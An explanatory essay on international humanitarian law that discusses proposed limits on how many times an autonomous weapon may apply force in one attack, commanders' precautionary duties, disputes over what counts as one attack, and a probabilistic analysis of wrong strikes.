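# Limits on how many times an autonomous weapon may apply force in one attack, and the commander's legal duties

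## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to apply force many times in one attack?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Some of these weapons can strike only once, but others can strike many times after a single human decision. The person who makes that decision does not know in advance which objects the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, still requires the commander, meaning whoever plans or decides upon an attack, to judge beforehand whether the targets are lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Officers are used to judging a single strike this way, but less used to judging forty at once against vehicles that nobody has yet seen.

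States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By 2019 many participants accepted that a human should in some way limit where and for how long a weapon searches. In August 2019, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, proposed in *Target profiles* that commanders should also have duties about how many times a weapon may apply force in an attack and what effects that force has.

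### From sensor to strike

Moyes starts from a process that all these weapons share. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, and a machine compares the data with a set of conditions. If the data meet the conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place, without a human looking at the data first. The process runs within a bounded area and period, which may be a few seconds around a ship or many months in a minefield.

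A crew fires an ordinary artillery shell at a point where the commander believes an enemy gun stands. The intelligence may be wrong and the shell may fall short, but a person chose the place and time of the strike. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what", because the commander chooses a type of thing, and the place and time of the strike depend on what the sensors happen to detect.

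Some guided weapons fall between the two because a person chooses the object to strike but not the point of impact. For example, an operator may pick out one radar signal and send a missile that homes in on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), excludes such weapons from its definition because "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

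### What a target profile catches

A weapon designed to attack a kind of target needs a physical proxy for it. The weapon's target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. The landmine is the simplest case. Designers intend an anti-personnel mine to explode under an enemy soldier, but the spring under its pressure plate responds only to weight. A common threshold is about 10 kilograms. Anything that presses harder sets the mine off, including civilians, animals and vehicles.

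An anti-vehicle mine uses the same mechanism with a higher threshold, around 150 kilograms, as a proxy for a tank. Fewer things press that hard, so the profile is narrower, but it can still include people. Moyes cites 2001 research for the British charity Landmine Action, in which biomechanics specialists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can easily exceed 150 kilograms of downward force.

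Newer weapons respond to other signals. Some anti-armour munitions detect a pattern of heat and shape, some torpedoes an acoustic signature, and some missile defences a radar signature. With a good sensor, the profile can closely match the intended target. Moyes gives the example of a system programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. But a tighter profile will miss real targets that look slightly unusual. A looser profile may be tolerable in a desert full of tanks but not on a road that buses also use.

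A wrong strike occurs when a weapon applies force to something that matches its profile but is not an intended, lawful target. This can happen without any malfunction. A mine that explodes under a skipping child, for example, has worked as designed. The number of strikes matters because this mismatch between profile and intention is present every time the weapon meets a new object, and better maintenance cannot remove it.

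Experts disagree about whether mines legally count as autonomous weapons. The ICRC considers them unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that many participants in the CCW talks do not consider them autonomous weapons, and he agrees because a mine does not search for anything or choose between targets. The dispute affects the scope of a future treaty but not how a target profile works.

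### Applications, engagements and attacks

Strikes can be counted in several units that are easy to confuse. An application of force is one release of force at one time and place, such as one warhead detonating or one burst of gunfire. An engagement is the use of force against one target, and it may take more than one application. Diplomats mostly talk of engagements, because the standard definitions and the draft text before the CCW's expert group refer to weapons that "select and engage" targets. "Attack" is a legal term, defined in Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that contains the main rules on the subject, as any violent act against the enemy, including in defence. The commander's legal judgements apply to each attack.

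With one missile fired at one radar, all of these come to one. Other weapons pull them apart.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has a great deal of freedom, but each one launched can apply force at most once. As Sari describes it, the Harpy flies to an area that its operators have programmed, circles there and listens for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures. If it finds a match, it dives onto the emitter and destroys both the radar and itself, but it aborts the attack if the radar falls silent before impact. The operators need not know where any radar is when they launch. According to one account that Sari cites, the weapon can search for two and a half hours and has a range of more than 300 miles.

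The Phalanx, by contrast, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that gives a ship its last layer of protection against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has made a kill. Military.com's *MK-15 Phalanx* gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. At that rate, the gun fires 75 rounds a second and empties its magazine in about 21 seconds. It makes little sense to count each round as a separate application of force, so the unit has to be the burst. Two bursts at one incoming missile are two applications in one engagement. If a second missile follows, the gun can begin another engagement without a new human decision, and all of this happens within a small volume of air around one ship.

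A single BONUS artillery shell can apply force at most twice, possibly in two engagements against different vehicles. The shell opens above the target area and releases two sensor-fuzed munitions, which search a footprint of up to 32,000 square metres, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*. The U.S. Army's *The king of battle gets stronger* explains that each munition searches independently for armoured vehicles. When it detects one, it fires an explosively formed penetrator, a metal slug shaped and driven forward by the explosion, through the vehicle's roof. In the market research notice *155 mm BONUS MK 2 Munition*, U.S. Army Contracting Command sought manufacturers for a potential output of up to 450 shells a month, which would carry 900 of these munitions.

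Lawyers disagree on how many attacks that shell has carried out. Maya Brehm writes in *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) that most commentators accept that one attack can include a series of force applications and several targets, while the ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, whether it involves one strike or several at once.

Groups of armed drones are harder to classify, partly because people use the word "swarm" for almost any large group of drones. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, where commentators routinely apply it to large Russian raids with Shahed attack drones. How to count applications of force depends on who picks the targets. In August 2026, the company Auterion demonstrated five small quadcopters against a Cold War tank on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026),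 a Ukrainian-language account of a Bloomberg report, describes how the operator zoomed in on the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on it, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosive, then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another.

That was five applications of force in one engagement, and the system was not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person had chosen the tank. If the operator had instead told the five drones to find armoured vehicles somewhere beyond the tree line, there might have been five engagements, each with a vehicle that no human had looked at. The hardware and the single press of the button could be the same in both cases, and the difference can be a matter of settings. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition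 with automatic target recognition. The operator normally assigns a target to each weapon, but according to the manufacturer, the user's own rules determine whether a weapon may strike something else when it cannot find that target.

It is hard to say how far armed forces have already moved in that direction. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that Russia and Ukraine both field drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them. McAuliffe thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years, though this has not happened yet. In the same month, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and struck a target using a map that humans had drawn.

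The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use the autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, military radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can step in. Under those conditions, applying force many times does little harm, because almost everything that matches the target profile is a proper target. Mines are the major exception. The ICRC worries that these conditions are loosening, with more types of target, more offensive loitering munitions and work on swarms.

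### The two duties

Most of Moyes's paper is about target profiles. He suggests, for instance, that states could prohibit profiles that represent people and profiles that change while the weapon is in use. He discusses the duties on force near the end and words them tentatively, saying that there "could be" such duties.

One of them would require the number of applications of force that a system may undertake within an individual attack to be "set or controlled" so that a human commander can fulfil their legal obligations. The other would require the commander to understand the "actual force effects" that the system may apply in that attack, and to make the legal judgements on that basis. Force effects are what the force physically does to people and objects. They include blast, fragments and harm that follows later, for example because a strike has cut off a neighbourhood's water.

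"Set" and "controlled" differ slightly. A commander sets a number by loading eight munitions instead of forty, or by programming a cap after which the weapon must stop until a human decides again on current information (a re-authorisation). "Controlled" seems to allow looser means, such as an operator who watches the strikes and can halt them. Moyes does not say which means would be enough. He is a little firmer in the questions for states that close his paper, where he asks whether it is reasonable that the number "should be set by a human commander".

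The duty to limit how many times a weapon applies force addresses a different problem from the duty to limit area and duration. Moyes argues for limiting area and duration because the wider the area and the longer the search, the less the commander can know about what the weapon will meet, and the more time there is for the facts to change. The number of applications matters, in his account, because even a well-informed commander is using a target profile that will sometimes match the wrong thing, and each further application of force is another chance for that to happen.

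Existing weapons support Moyes's view that the number of strikes is separate from area and duration. A Harpy searches a very large area for a long time but strikes only once, while a Phalanx covers a small area in short bursts of activity but strikes many times. Limits on area and duration would therefore restrict the Harpy heavily and the Phalanx very little. Moyes does not spell out a further, practical difference, which is that limits on area and duration protect civilians only as well as the commander has understood the area. A limit of eight strikes, by contrast, allows at most eight mistaken ones even if the commander has misjudged the area.

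The size of each strike needs separate treatment for a similar reason. A warhead that throws blast and fragments across a street harms people near the target in a way that a single bullet or formed penetrator usually does not. A commander using an ordinary bomb can study the surroundings of the aim point, but an autonomous weapon has no aim point to study and may apply force anywhere in an area where a match occurs. Eight large warheads may well do more harm than forty small ones, so counting strikes is not enough to judge the harm.

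Moyes considered fixed numerical limits but did not propose any, writing that such metrics are "perhaps inevitably arbitrary". Because the category covers so many different technologies, he preferred general principles for the time being. He noted, however, that the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions uses a limited number of submunitions as one of its tests. The variety of existing systems gives his position some support. A universal limit of five applications would not restrict a single Harpy, but it could force a ship's gun to stop firing in the middle of an incoming missile salvo.

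### An invented example

A single case makes the later arguments easier to follow. The weapon in it is invented, and its figures describe no real system.

A launcher releases up to 40 munitions after one decision by one commander. They search a square area five kilometres on a side for one hour. Each carries one warhead and can strike once. The target profile is a pattern of heat and shape that matches an armoured vehicle, and any munition that detects an object fitting this profile strikes it without further human approval.

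The area is nearly 800 times the largest footprint that BAE Systems gives for a BONUS shell, so the commander has far more ground to know about, and an hour is long enough for traffic to enter it after the launch. The attack may involve between 0 and 40 applications of force. There could be fewer engagements than applications, since two munitions may attack the same vehicle. The commander knows the area, the hour, the profile and the maximum of 40, but not which vehicles will be there, how many of them will be civilian, or how often a tracked excavator with a hot engine will match the profile and be taken for a tank.

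## What must a commander judge before an attack, and where does one attack end?

The commander in the invented example must decide whether to release 40 munitions over 25 square kilometres. Most of the rules in Additional Protocol I that govern this decision apply to an "attack". Article 49 defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, but sets no start, end or maximum size. This causes no difficulty when a pilot drops one bomb on one bridge. But when a weapon picks its own targets for an hour, the commander's duties depend heavily on whether that hour counts as one attack or dozens.

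### The duties before an attack

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that two articles matter most for autonomous weapons. Article 51 prohibits certain kinds of attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take. The right-hand column of the table gives the matching rules in the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

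| Article | What the attacker must do | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51(4) | Launch no indiscriminate attacks | 11 and 12 |
| 51(5)(a) | Not bombard separate military objectives in a populated area as if they were one | 13 |
| 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Launch no attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 14 and 18 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | 16 |
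| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 17 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 20 |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | 21 |

An attack is indiscriminate under Article 51(4) if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, but a civilian lorry meets it only while the enemy is using it, for example to carry troops. The ICRC gives the example of a commander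 who activates an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate, as is one by a commander who does not know what else might trigger the weapon.

The commander judges proportionality before the attack, based on what they could reasonably expect. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe an attacker who reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills fifteen. The attacker has complied with the proportionality rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher add that "excessive" has no accepted definition and that a target's value changes with the battle. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far behind the lines.

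The precautions in Article 57 depend on what is "feasible", meaning practicable given the humanitarian and military circumstances. States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's military manual permits an attack if this is more likely than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty".

### Who owes these duties, and when a breach is a crime

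The duties in Article 57(2) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought this could only mean senior commanders. According to Sari, a broader view now prevails. Under the British manual, responsibility runs from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, and the test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. An officer who chose the five-kilometre square in the example might therefore owe some of these duties alongside the commander who approved the launch.

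Some states would put all of the responsibility on one commander, while others accept that it can be spread along the chain of command, according to a 2021 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac. Critics of the second view worry that it would leave nobody fully responsible.

States outside the Protocol owe most of the same duties. The United States has never joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher write that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, including the ban on undirected attacks, the proportionality rule and the precautions in Article 57.

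A commander who breaks one of these rules has not necessarily committed a crime. SIPRI explains that for a war crimes conviction, prosecutors must show a serious violation, a recognised form of participation such as committing or ordering it, and a guilty state of mind. With autonomous weapons, state of mind is likely to be the hardest of these to prove. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach if the person acts wilfully and knows that the civilian harm will be excessive. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires knowledge and intent. It also sets a higher threshold for harm, which must be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Careless verification of a target breaches Article 57 but is not by itself a grave breach under the Protocol.

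Commanders can also be liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol cover superiors who fail to act, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists them among the rules that bear on a defence organisation's AI systems. But a weapon is not a subordinate in this sense, because only natural persons can commit crimes under the Rome Statute. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon would normally answer for the launch itself, based on what they knew at that moment. One awkward result is that a commander who formed no definite idea of what 40 munitions would hit may be harder to convict than one who foresaw that they would hit a bus.

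### Article 36's argument about the expanding attack

Article 36 saw a related danger in 2015, four years before Moyes proposed his two duties. Article 36's *CCW meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems* is the text of remarks that the organisation made to diplomats that April. (The organisation shares its name with the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons.)

Article 36 argues that the law is addressed to humans, and that a machine can calculate but does not make legal judgements. Humans must therefore apply the rules to each attack in its specific circumstances. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several applications of force. But if a machine may keep applying force after one human decision, and everything it does still counts as the same attack, one legal judgement has to cover a longer and longer series of events. This reduces human control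 even though nobody has broken a rule.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a commander activates a weapon along an entire front for a month, with a profile for armoured vehicles. If the month is one attack, the commander must compare all the civilian harm expected in that time with the advantage of destroying an unknown number of vehicles in unknown places. They could say little more than that destroying enemy armour is useful and that some civilians will probably die. Another officer or a court could check almost nothing in that judgement.

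Article 36 concludes that an attack must be bounded in time and space tightly enough for the commander to gather the information needed to judge its military value, risk to civilians and legality. The remarks list four things that weaken control: a longer operation, a wider area, broader proxy indicators, and surroundings with more people and objects that match those indicators. The list does not include the number of strikes, which Moyes added only in 2019.

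So the 2015 argument supports bounds in general better than it supports a bound on the number of strikes. That number affects the total harm and total advantage the commander has to weigh, and a bound on it needs a separate argument.

### Judging the attack as a whole

States have long resisted judging attacks strike by strike. The ICRC lists ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that have declared that military advantage must be assessed from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The U.S. Law of War Manual takes a similar position. This makes sense because a raid on a coastal road may achieve little by itself but a great deal if it draws defenders away from a landing elsewhere.

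Armed forces also approve large operations with one decision. In NATO's targeting process, as Sari describes it, the joint force commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which then becomes an order to subordinate forces. If one approval can cover two hundred strikes, one could argue that it can also cover 40 munitions.

The declarations give this reply only limited support, because they concern military advantage. They do not say that a commander may ignore the civilian harm from the rest of the attack, or that verifying one target is enough for all the others. The ICRC adds that even an attack taken as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. In its view, a commander may weigh several strikes together only if they are related, for example because they serve to destroy one composite objective. Its example is loitering weapons launched at radars as part of a larger air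 attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The commander may value each strike by what it contributes to that larger attack. Without such a link, each strike must be justified by its own advantage.

The comparison with NATO's list is also weaker than it looks. Before the commander signs the list, staff have gathered intelligence on each of its two hundred targets, lawyers have advised on each one, and a separate validation step has checked that each is lawful to attack. In the 40-munition launch, there is only one description of a kind of vehicle, and nobody has examined any particular vehicle. Military practice therefore supports grouping known targets much better than it supports grouping unknown ones.

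Grouping strikes into one attack can change whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Suppose an attack consists of ten strikes. Nine target tanks in open fields, with no civilians nearby. The tenth targets a broken-down armoured vehicle beside a clinic, and the commander expects it to kill six civilians. Those deaths would probably be excessive if the commander judged the tenth strike alone, but might not be if the commander weighed them against the destruction of all ten vehicles.

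It is harder to make the opposite mistake of approving a disproportionate attack because each strike in it is proportionate. Let *h* be the expected harm from one strike, *a* its military advantage, and *k* the most harm that a reasonable commander would accept per unit of advantage. If *h* ≤ *ka* for every strike, and if harm and advantage simply add up, the total harm is also within *k* times the total advantage. But the total can be within this limit even when one strike exceeds it, as in the clinic example. Proportionality is not really this numerical, but this difference explains why judging strikes one at a time usually protects civilians better than judging them together.

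A separate limit on civilian harm for each target protects civilians less well when the military advantages of destroying the targets do not add up. The fortieth tank may be worth much less than the first if the enemy unit has stopped fighting by then. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a weapon could be programmed with a limit on civilian harm for each type of target, and that one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. With 40 munitions, that limit could allow 40 civilian deaths, including deaths from strikes on tanks whose destruction no longer mattered. Schmitt and Thurnher recognize this problem, at least for a single target, and say the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable to the situation. But they also think a concentration of tanks can justify accepting more harm per tank than a lone tank would.

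### Before the launch or after it?

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. If the launcher in the example engages 40 vehicles, it carries out 40 attacks that all started at the same moment.

This follows from the ICRC's premise that humans must make the legal assessments. No human step remains after activation, so the assessments must come before it. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks to the moment somebody lays the mine. Before the launch, the commander must therefore make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time during the hour. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict constraints, and it recommends limiting the number of strikes as one of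 them.

Schmitt and Thurnher start from a similar point but reach a more permissive result. They write that, for the immediate future, humans will make the proportionality decision by launching the weapon into a particular environment, programming it or revising its instructions remotely. These people must judge whether the "ensuing attacks" are likely to cause excessive harm, given what the weapon can do and where it will operate. The plural suggests that one launch can lead to many attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher derive no limit on the number, and they stress that machines and people are held to the same standard of reasonableness.

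Sari thinks the ICRC is wrong about the timing of verification. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a thing, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other three tasks concerned. The last task needs a particular object, and there is none yet at activation, so nobody can finish verification then. For example, a commander may already know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not show whether an object that a sensor later finds is a launcher or a lorry.

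Sari draws the same conclusion about proportionality, which in his view arises only once the actual target is known. The assessment must therefore be completed after launch. A human could do this with data from the weapon's sensors, or the machine could either do it or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Sari argues that if only humans may make these assessments, and must do so before activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

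Sari's argument about verification is strong. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have looked at particular incidents. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, which Sari cites, the appeals judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. A commander could not defend a wrong strike on a bus by pointing out that the square was full of tanks.

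Sari's argument is less convincing on proportionality. The rule covers attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can form an expectation about a range of possible targets without knowing which will appear. A commander who releases 40 munitions over a crowded town has already made a decision that the rule ought to cover. Sari insists that the commander keeps the legal duties and must arrange for someone or something to carry them out, but he places the proportionality judgement itself after the release.

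Sari and the ICRC are closer than their dispute suggests on how much a single verification can cover. If each particular object must be verified, 40 vehicles need 40 verifications, however large the operation. Sari and the ICRC do disagree about when the judgement takes place and whether a machine may make any part of it.

McFarland writes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the law specifies no type or degree of human intervention, but that the people responsible must keep the practical ability to meet whatever obligations they have. They need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and enough ability to change that behaviour when circumstances change, including by suspending the attack. McFarland describes this task as risk management. Armed forces already use some missiles that nobody can steer after launch, so a lack of intervention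 is not unlawful in itself. But he lists "runaway failure", in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene, among the risks particular to autonomous weapons. A weapon that can strike 40 times has much more opportunity to fail in this way than one that can strike once.

### Several targets in one town

Article 51(5)(a) limits how far a commander may group targets. It prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. The rule is aimed at area bombing, in which an air force bombs everything in a district that contains a few factories and railway yards. The ICRC points out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines contains the same prohibition. States have therefore already applied the idea to a weapon that lies in place until something sets it off.

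Under the rule, a commander may not declare a town with five scattered tanks to be one target and spread munitions across it. The rule does not determine how many attacks there are, because one attack can have several separate objectives. If each of 40 munitions homes in on an individual vehicle, the commander has arguably treated the vehicles as separate objectives, even though one decision released all the munitions. The rule does not apply in open country without a concentration of civilians.

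SIPRI sets out two possible readings of the rule for autonomous weapons, without choosing between them. Under the first, a weapon may not attack several distinct targets in one mission without fresh authorisation from its user. Under the second, it may, provided that the targets belong to one larger, coherent military objective. The wording gives little support to requiring fresh authorisation, because the rule is meant to prevent the harm caused by hitting whatever lies between the targets, and a munition that hits only a tank does not cause that harm. A munition with a loose target profile that also matches buses could still cause it.

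### One attack or forty?

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has proposed a scale for the size of an autonomous attack. The institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives the example of a commander who uses one weapon twice in a day. At noon the weapon fires seven shots at the four tanks of a platoon, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting each shot as an attack gives 13 attacks, and counting each target gives eight. Kwik's method, which is based on how close the strikes are in time and space, gives five. The paper doesn't explain this count, but presumably the platoon is one attack and the four tanks on separate routes are four.

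We can apply the same approach to the invented launcher. Suppose 18 of its 40 munitions hit a total of 15 vehicles within the hour, with three of the vehicles each hit by two munitions at almost the same moment. Nine of the vehicles are in one column on a road, and the other six are scattered across the square.

The launch amounts to 18 attacks if each shot counts as one, or 15 if each target does, which is also the ICRC's answer. Kwik's method would probably give seven, with the column as one attack and the six scattered vehicles as one each. The broadest setting on his scale gives one attack, because it groups all targets that share a characteristic and every vehicle matched the same profile. In a 2019 paper that SIPRI quotes, the United States suggested that a single firing "might only be one part" of an attack and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. The launch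 could then be part of a larger attack that also involves artillery and aircraft.

Most of these counts are known only afterwards, so at launch the commander must judge each attack without knowing whether there will be none, seven or 40. On the narrow readings, the judgement therefore has to be conditional: whether a strike would be lawful on anything that might match the profile in that square during that hour. On the broad readings, the commander must weigh the total harm that the launch may be expected to cause against its total advantage. The maximum of 40 matters on either reading because it limits how many times the conditional judgement may have to hold, or how large the total harm could become.

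It is also unclear when an attack ends. SIPRI suggests that an attack could end when the weapon is switched off, runs out of munitions or stops searching. For the launcher, this would be at the end of the hour or after the fortieth strike, whichever came first. If the commander changed the target profile after 20 minutes, that might begin a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment. If the commander only paused and resumed the search, the old assessment might still be enough. The Protocol does not define the difference between starting a new attack and resuming an old one.

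### Does existing law already limit the number?

Existing law sets no numerical limit on how many times an autonomous weapon may apply force in one attack. Launching 40 munitions could be lawful in a desert where nothing moves except enemy armour, while launching even one could be unlawful in a town where the commander expects civilian vehicles to match the target profile.

The law does limit the number of strikes in a weaker sense. On the ICRC's reading, and probably on Schmitt and Thurnher's, a commander who cannot judge what 40 strikes would do may not launch a weapon that can carry out 40. The commander could comply by lowering the number, shortening the hour, shrinking the square, tightening the target profile or moving the attack to a place without civilians. Moyes's duty to set or control the number so that the commander can meet legal obligations would therefore add little to the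 law as these lawyers read it, except that the commander would have to address the number specifically.

The ICRC thinks that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already lead to many of the limits it recommends. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and offers this as a reason for a new treaty. It would limit the number of strikes to what a human can foresee at launch. Sari argues that the existing rules do not imply a limit on number, because later strikes are as lawful as the first if the weapon can verify each target to the standard the law requires of people and the other precautions are met. In Sari's view, the constraint is what the weapon, or a human who receives its data, can establish about each target after launch.

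The dispute over what counts as one attack also creates a problem for Moyes's wording, which refers to the number of applications of force "within an individual attack". If every engagement is a separate attack, each attack contains only one or two applications, and a limit would hardly restrict a launcher that can carry out 40 attacks in an hour. If the attack is the whole operation, the commander can allow more strikes by defining the operation more broadly. The ICRC partly avoids this by recommending limits on the number of strikes "in a single operation", although an operation has no fixed size either. A limit tied to each human activation of the weapon would be easier to apply, because an activation has a definite time and somebody has to order it.

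## How does the number of force applications change the risk of wrong strikes?

A limit on the number of strikes protects civilians only if more strikes bring more risk. Moyes claims in his paper for Article 36 that repetition "simply increases the risk of serious negative effects", but he gives no figures. The claim is broadly right, but "risk" could mean the expected number of wrong strikes, the chance of at least one, or the worst possible outcome, and these do not all grow in the same way. The hypothetical launcher with 40 munitions illustrates the difference, using error rates that are also hypothetical.

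### Independent mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that any one application of force is a wrong strike, and *n* the number of applications. The expected number of wrong strikes, meaning the average over many identical attacks, is *np*. If the strikes are also independent, so that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong strike is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.02, the results are:

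| Applications of force | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 55% |

A commander who launches all 40 munitions because each strike is 98% reliable will more likely than not cause at least one wrong strike. As the number of strikes rises, the chance of at least one wrong strike grows more slowly than the expected number of wrong strikes, because some attacks include several. Of many such 40-strike attacks, about 45% would have no wrong strikes, 36% would have one, 14% would have two and 5% would have three or more.

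Each extra strike adds the same 0.02 to the expected total, so this attack does not suddenly become unsafe at any particular number of strikes. This supports Moyes's suspicion that any fixed limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Where the error rate comes from

The manufacturer cannot supply a single value of *p*, because *p* depends on what is in the area as well as on the weapon. If the sensor accepts a fraction *d* of the tanks it examines and wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the civilian vehicles, then in an area with *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, about *fC* / (*fC* + *dT*) of the strikes are wrong.

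In an endnote, Moyes quotes a statement to the CCW, from a 2003 Russian paper, that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuzes able to classify an object with a probability above 0.95. Suppose the launcher's sensor is right 95% of the time about both tanks and civilian vehicles, and the square contains 12 tanks. If it also contains 12 civilian vehicles, 5% of strikes will be wrong. With 100 civilian vehicles, 30% will be wrong, and with 1,000, 81% will be, or about 33 of the 40 munitions. To keep wrong strikes at 2% with 100 civilian vehicles present, the sensor would have to mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 430 for a tank.

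The machine's own confidence score is not a safe substitute for a measured error rate. Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a study of neural networks that classify images. The networks generally identified objects about as well as people did. But when shown some patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

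With a loose profile, every vehicle in the area may match. Suppose the square contains 12 armoured and 3 civilian vehicles that all match, and the munitions strike at random without hitting any vehicle twice. Random choice is a reasonable model of what the commander knows at launch. One strike has a 20% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Five strikes hit one civilian vehicle on average, with about a 74% chance of hitting at least one. Ten strikes hit two on average, with about a 98% chance of hitting at least one. Fifteen strikes hit all three.

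The launcher's maximum of 40 does not protect anyone here, because there are only 15 vehicles to hit. A cap helps only if it is lower than the number of matching objects. The commander may not know that number, and new traffic entering the square during the hour would raise it.

The order of the strikes also affects how well a cap prevents wrong strikes. If the munitions shared their data and always attacked the clearest match first, the first 12 strikes might hit the 12 armoured vehicles and the last three might hit the civilian ones. A cap of 12 would then prevent every wrong strike while still allowing every lawful target to be hit. But munitions that search separately, as those in a BONUS shell do, cannot rank their targets in this way.

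### Shared mistakes

The munitions in one launch carry the same sensors, software and target profile, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, there is a 2% chance that the profile does not fit the area at all, in which case every strike is wrong, and otherwise every strike is right. For example, the enemy may have withdrawn during the night, so that only tracked farm machinery with hot engines remains. Each strike still has a 2% chance of being wrong, but an attack with any wrong strikes now consists entirely of them.

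| Result of 40 applications | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong strikes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | 45% | 98% |
| Chance of at least one | 55% | 2% |
| Chance that all 40 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |

When the mistake is shared, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 2% whether the launcher fires one munition or 40. The number of strikes still matters because it determines whether the same misjudgement destroys one tractor or 40.

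A misfit of this kind can arise when conditions change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how a model loses accuracy when the world no longer resembles its training data, for instance because a war has changed the surroundings or soldiers have changed their uniforms. Poor testing can also cause a misfit. Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

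Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warns that adversaries will try to make these systems form false beliefs about the world. In an attack with 40 munitions, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other 39.

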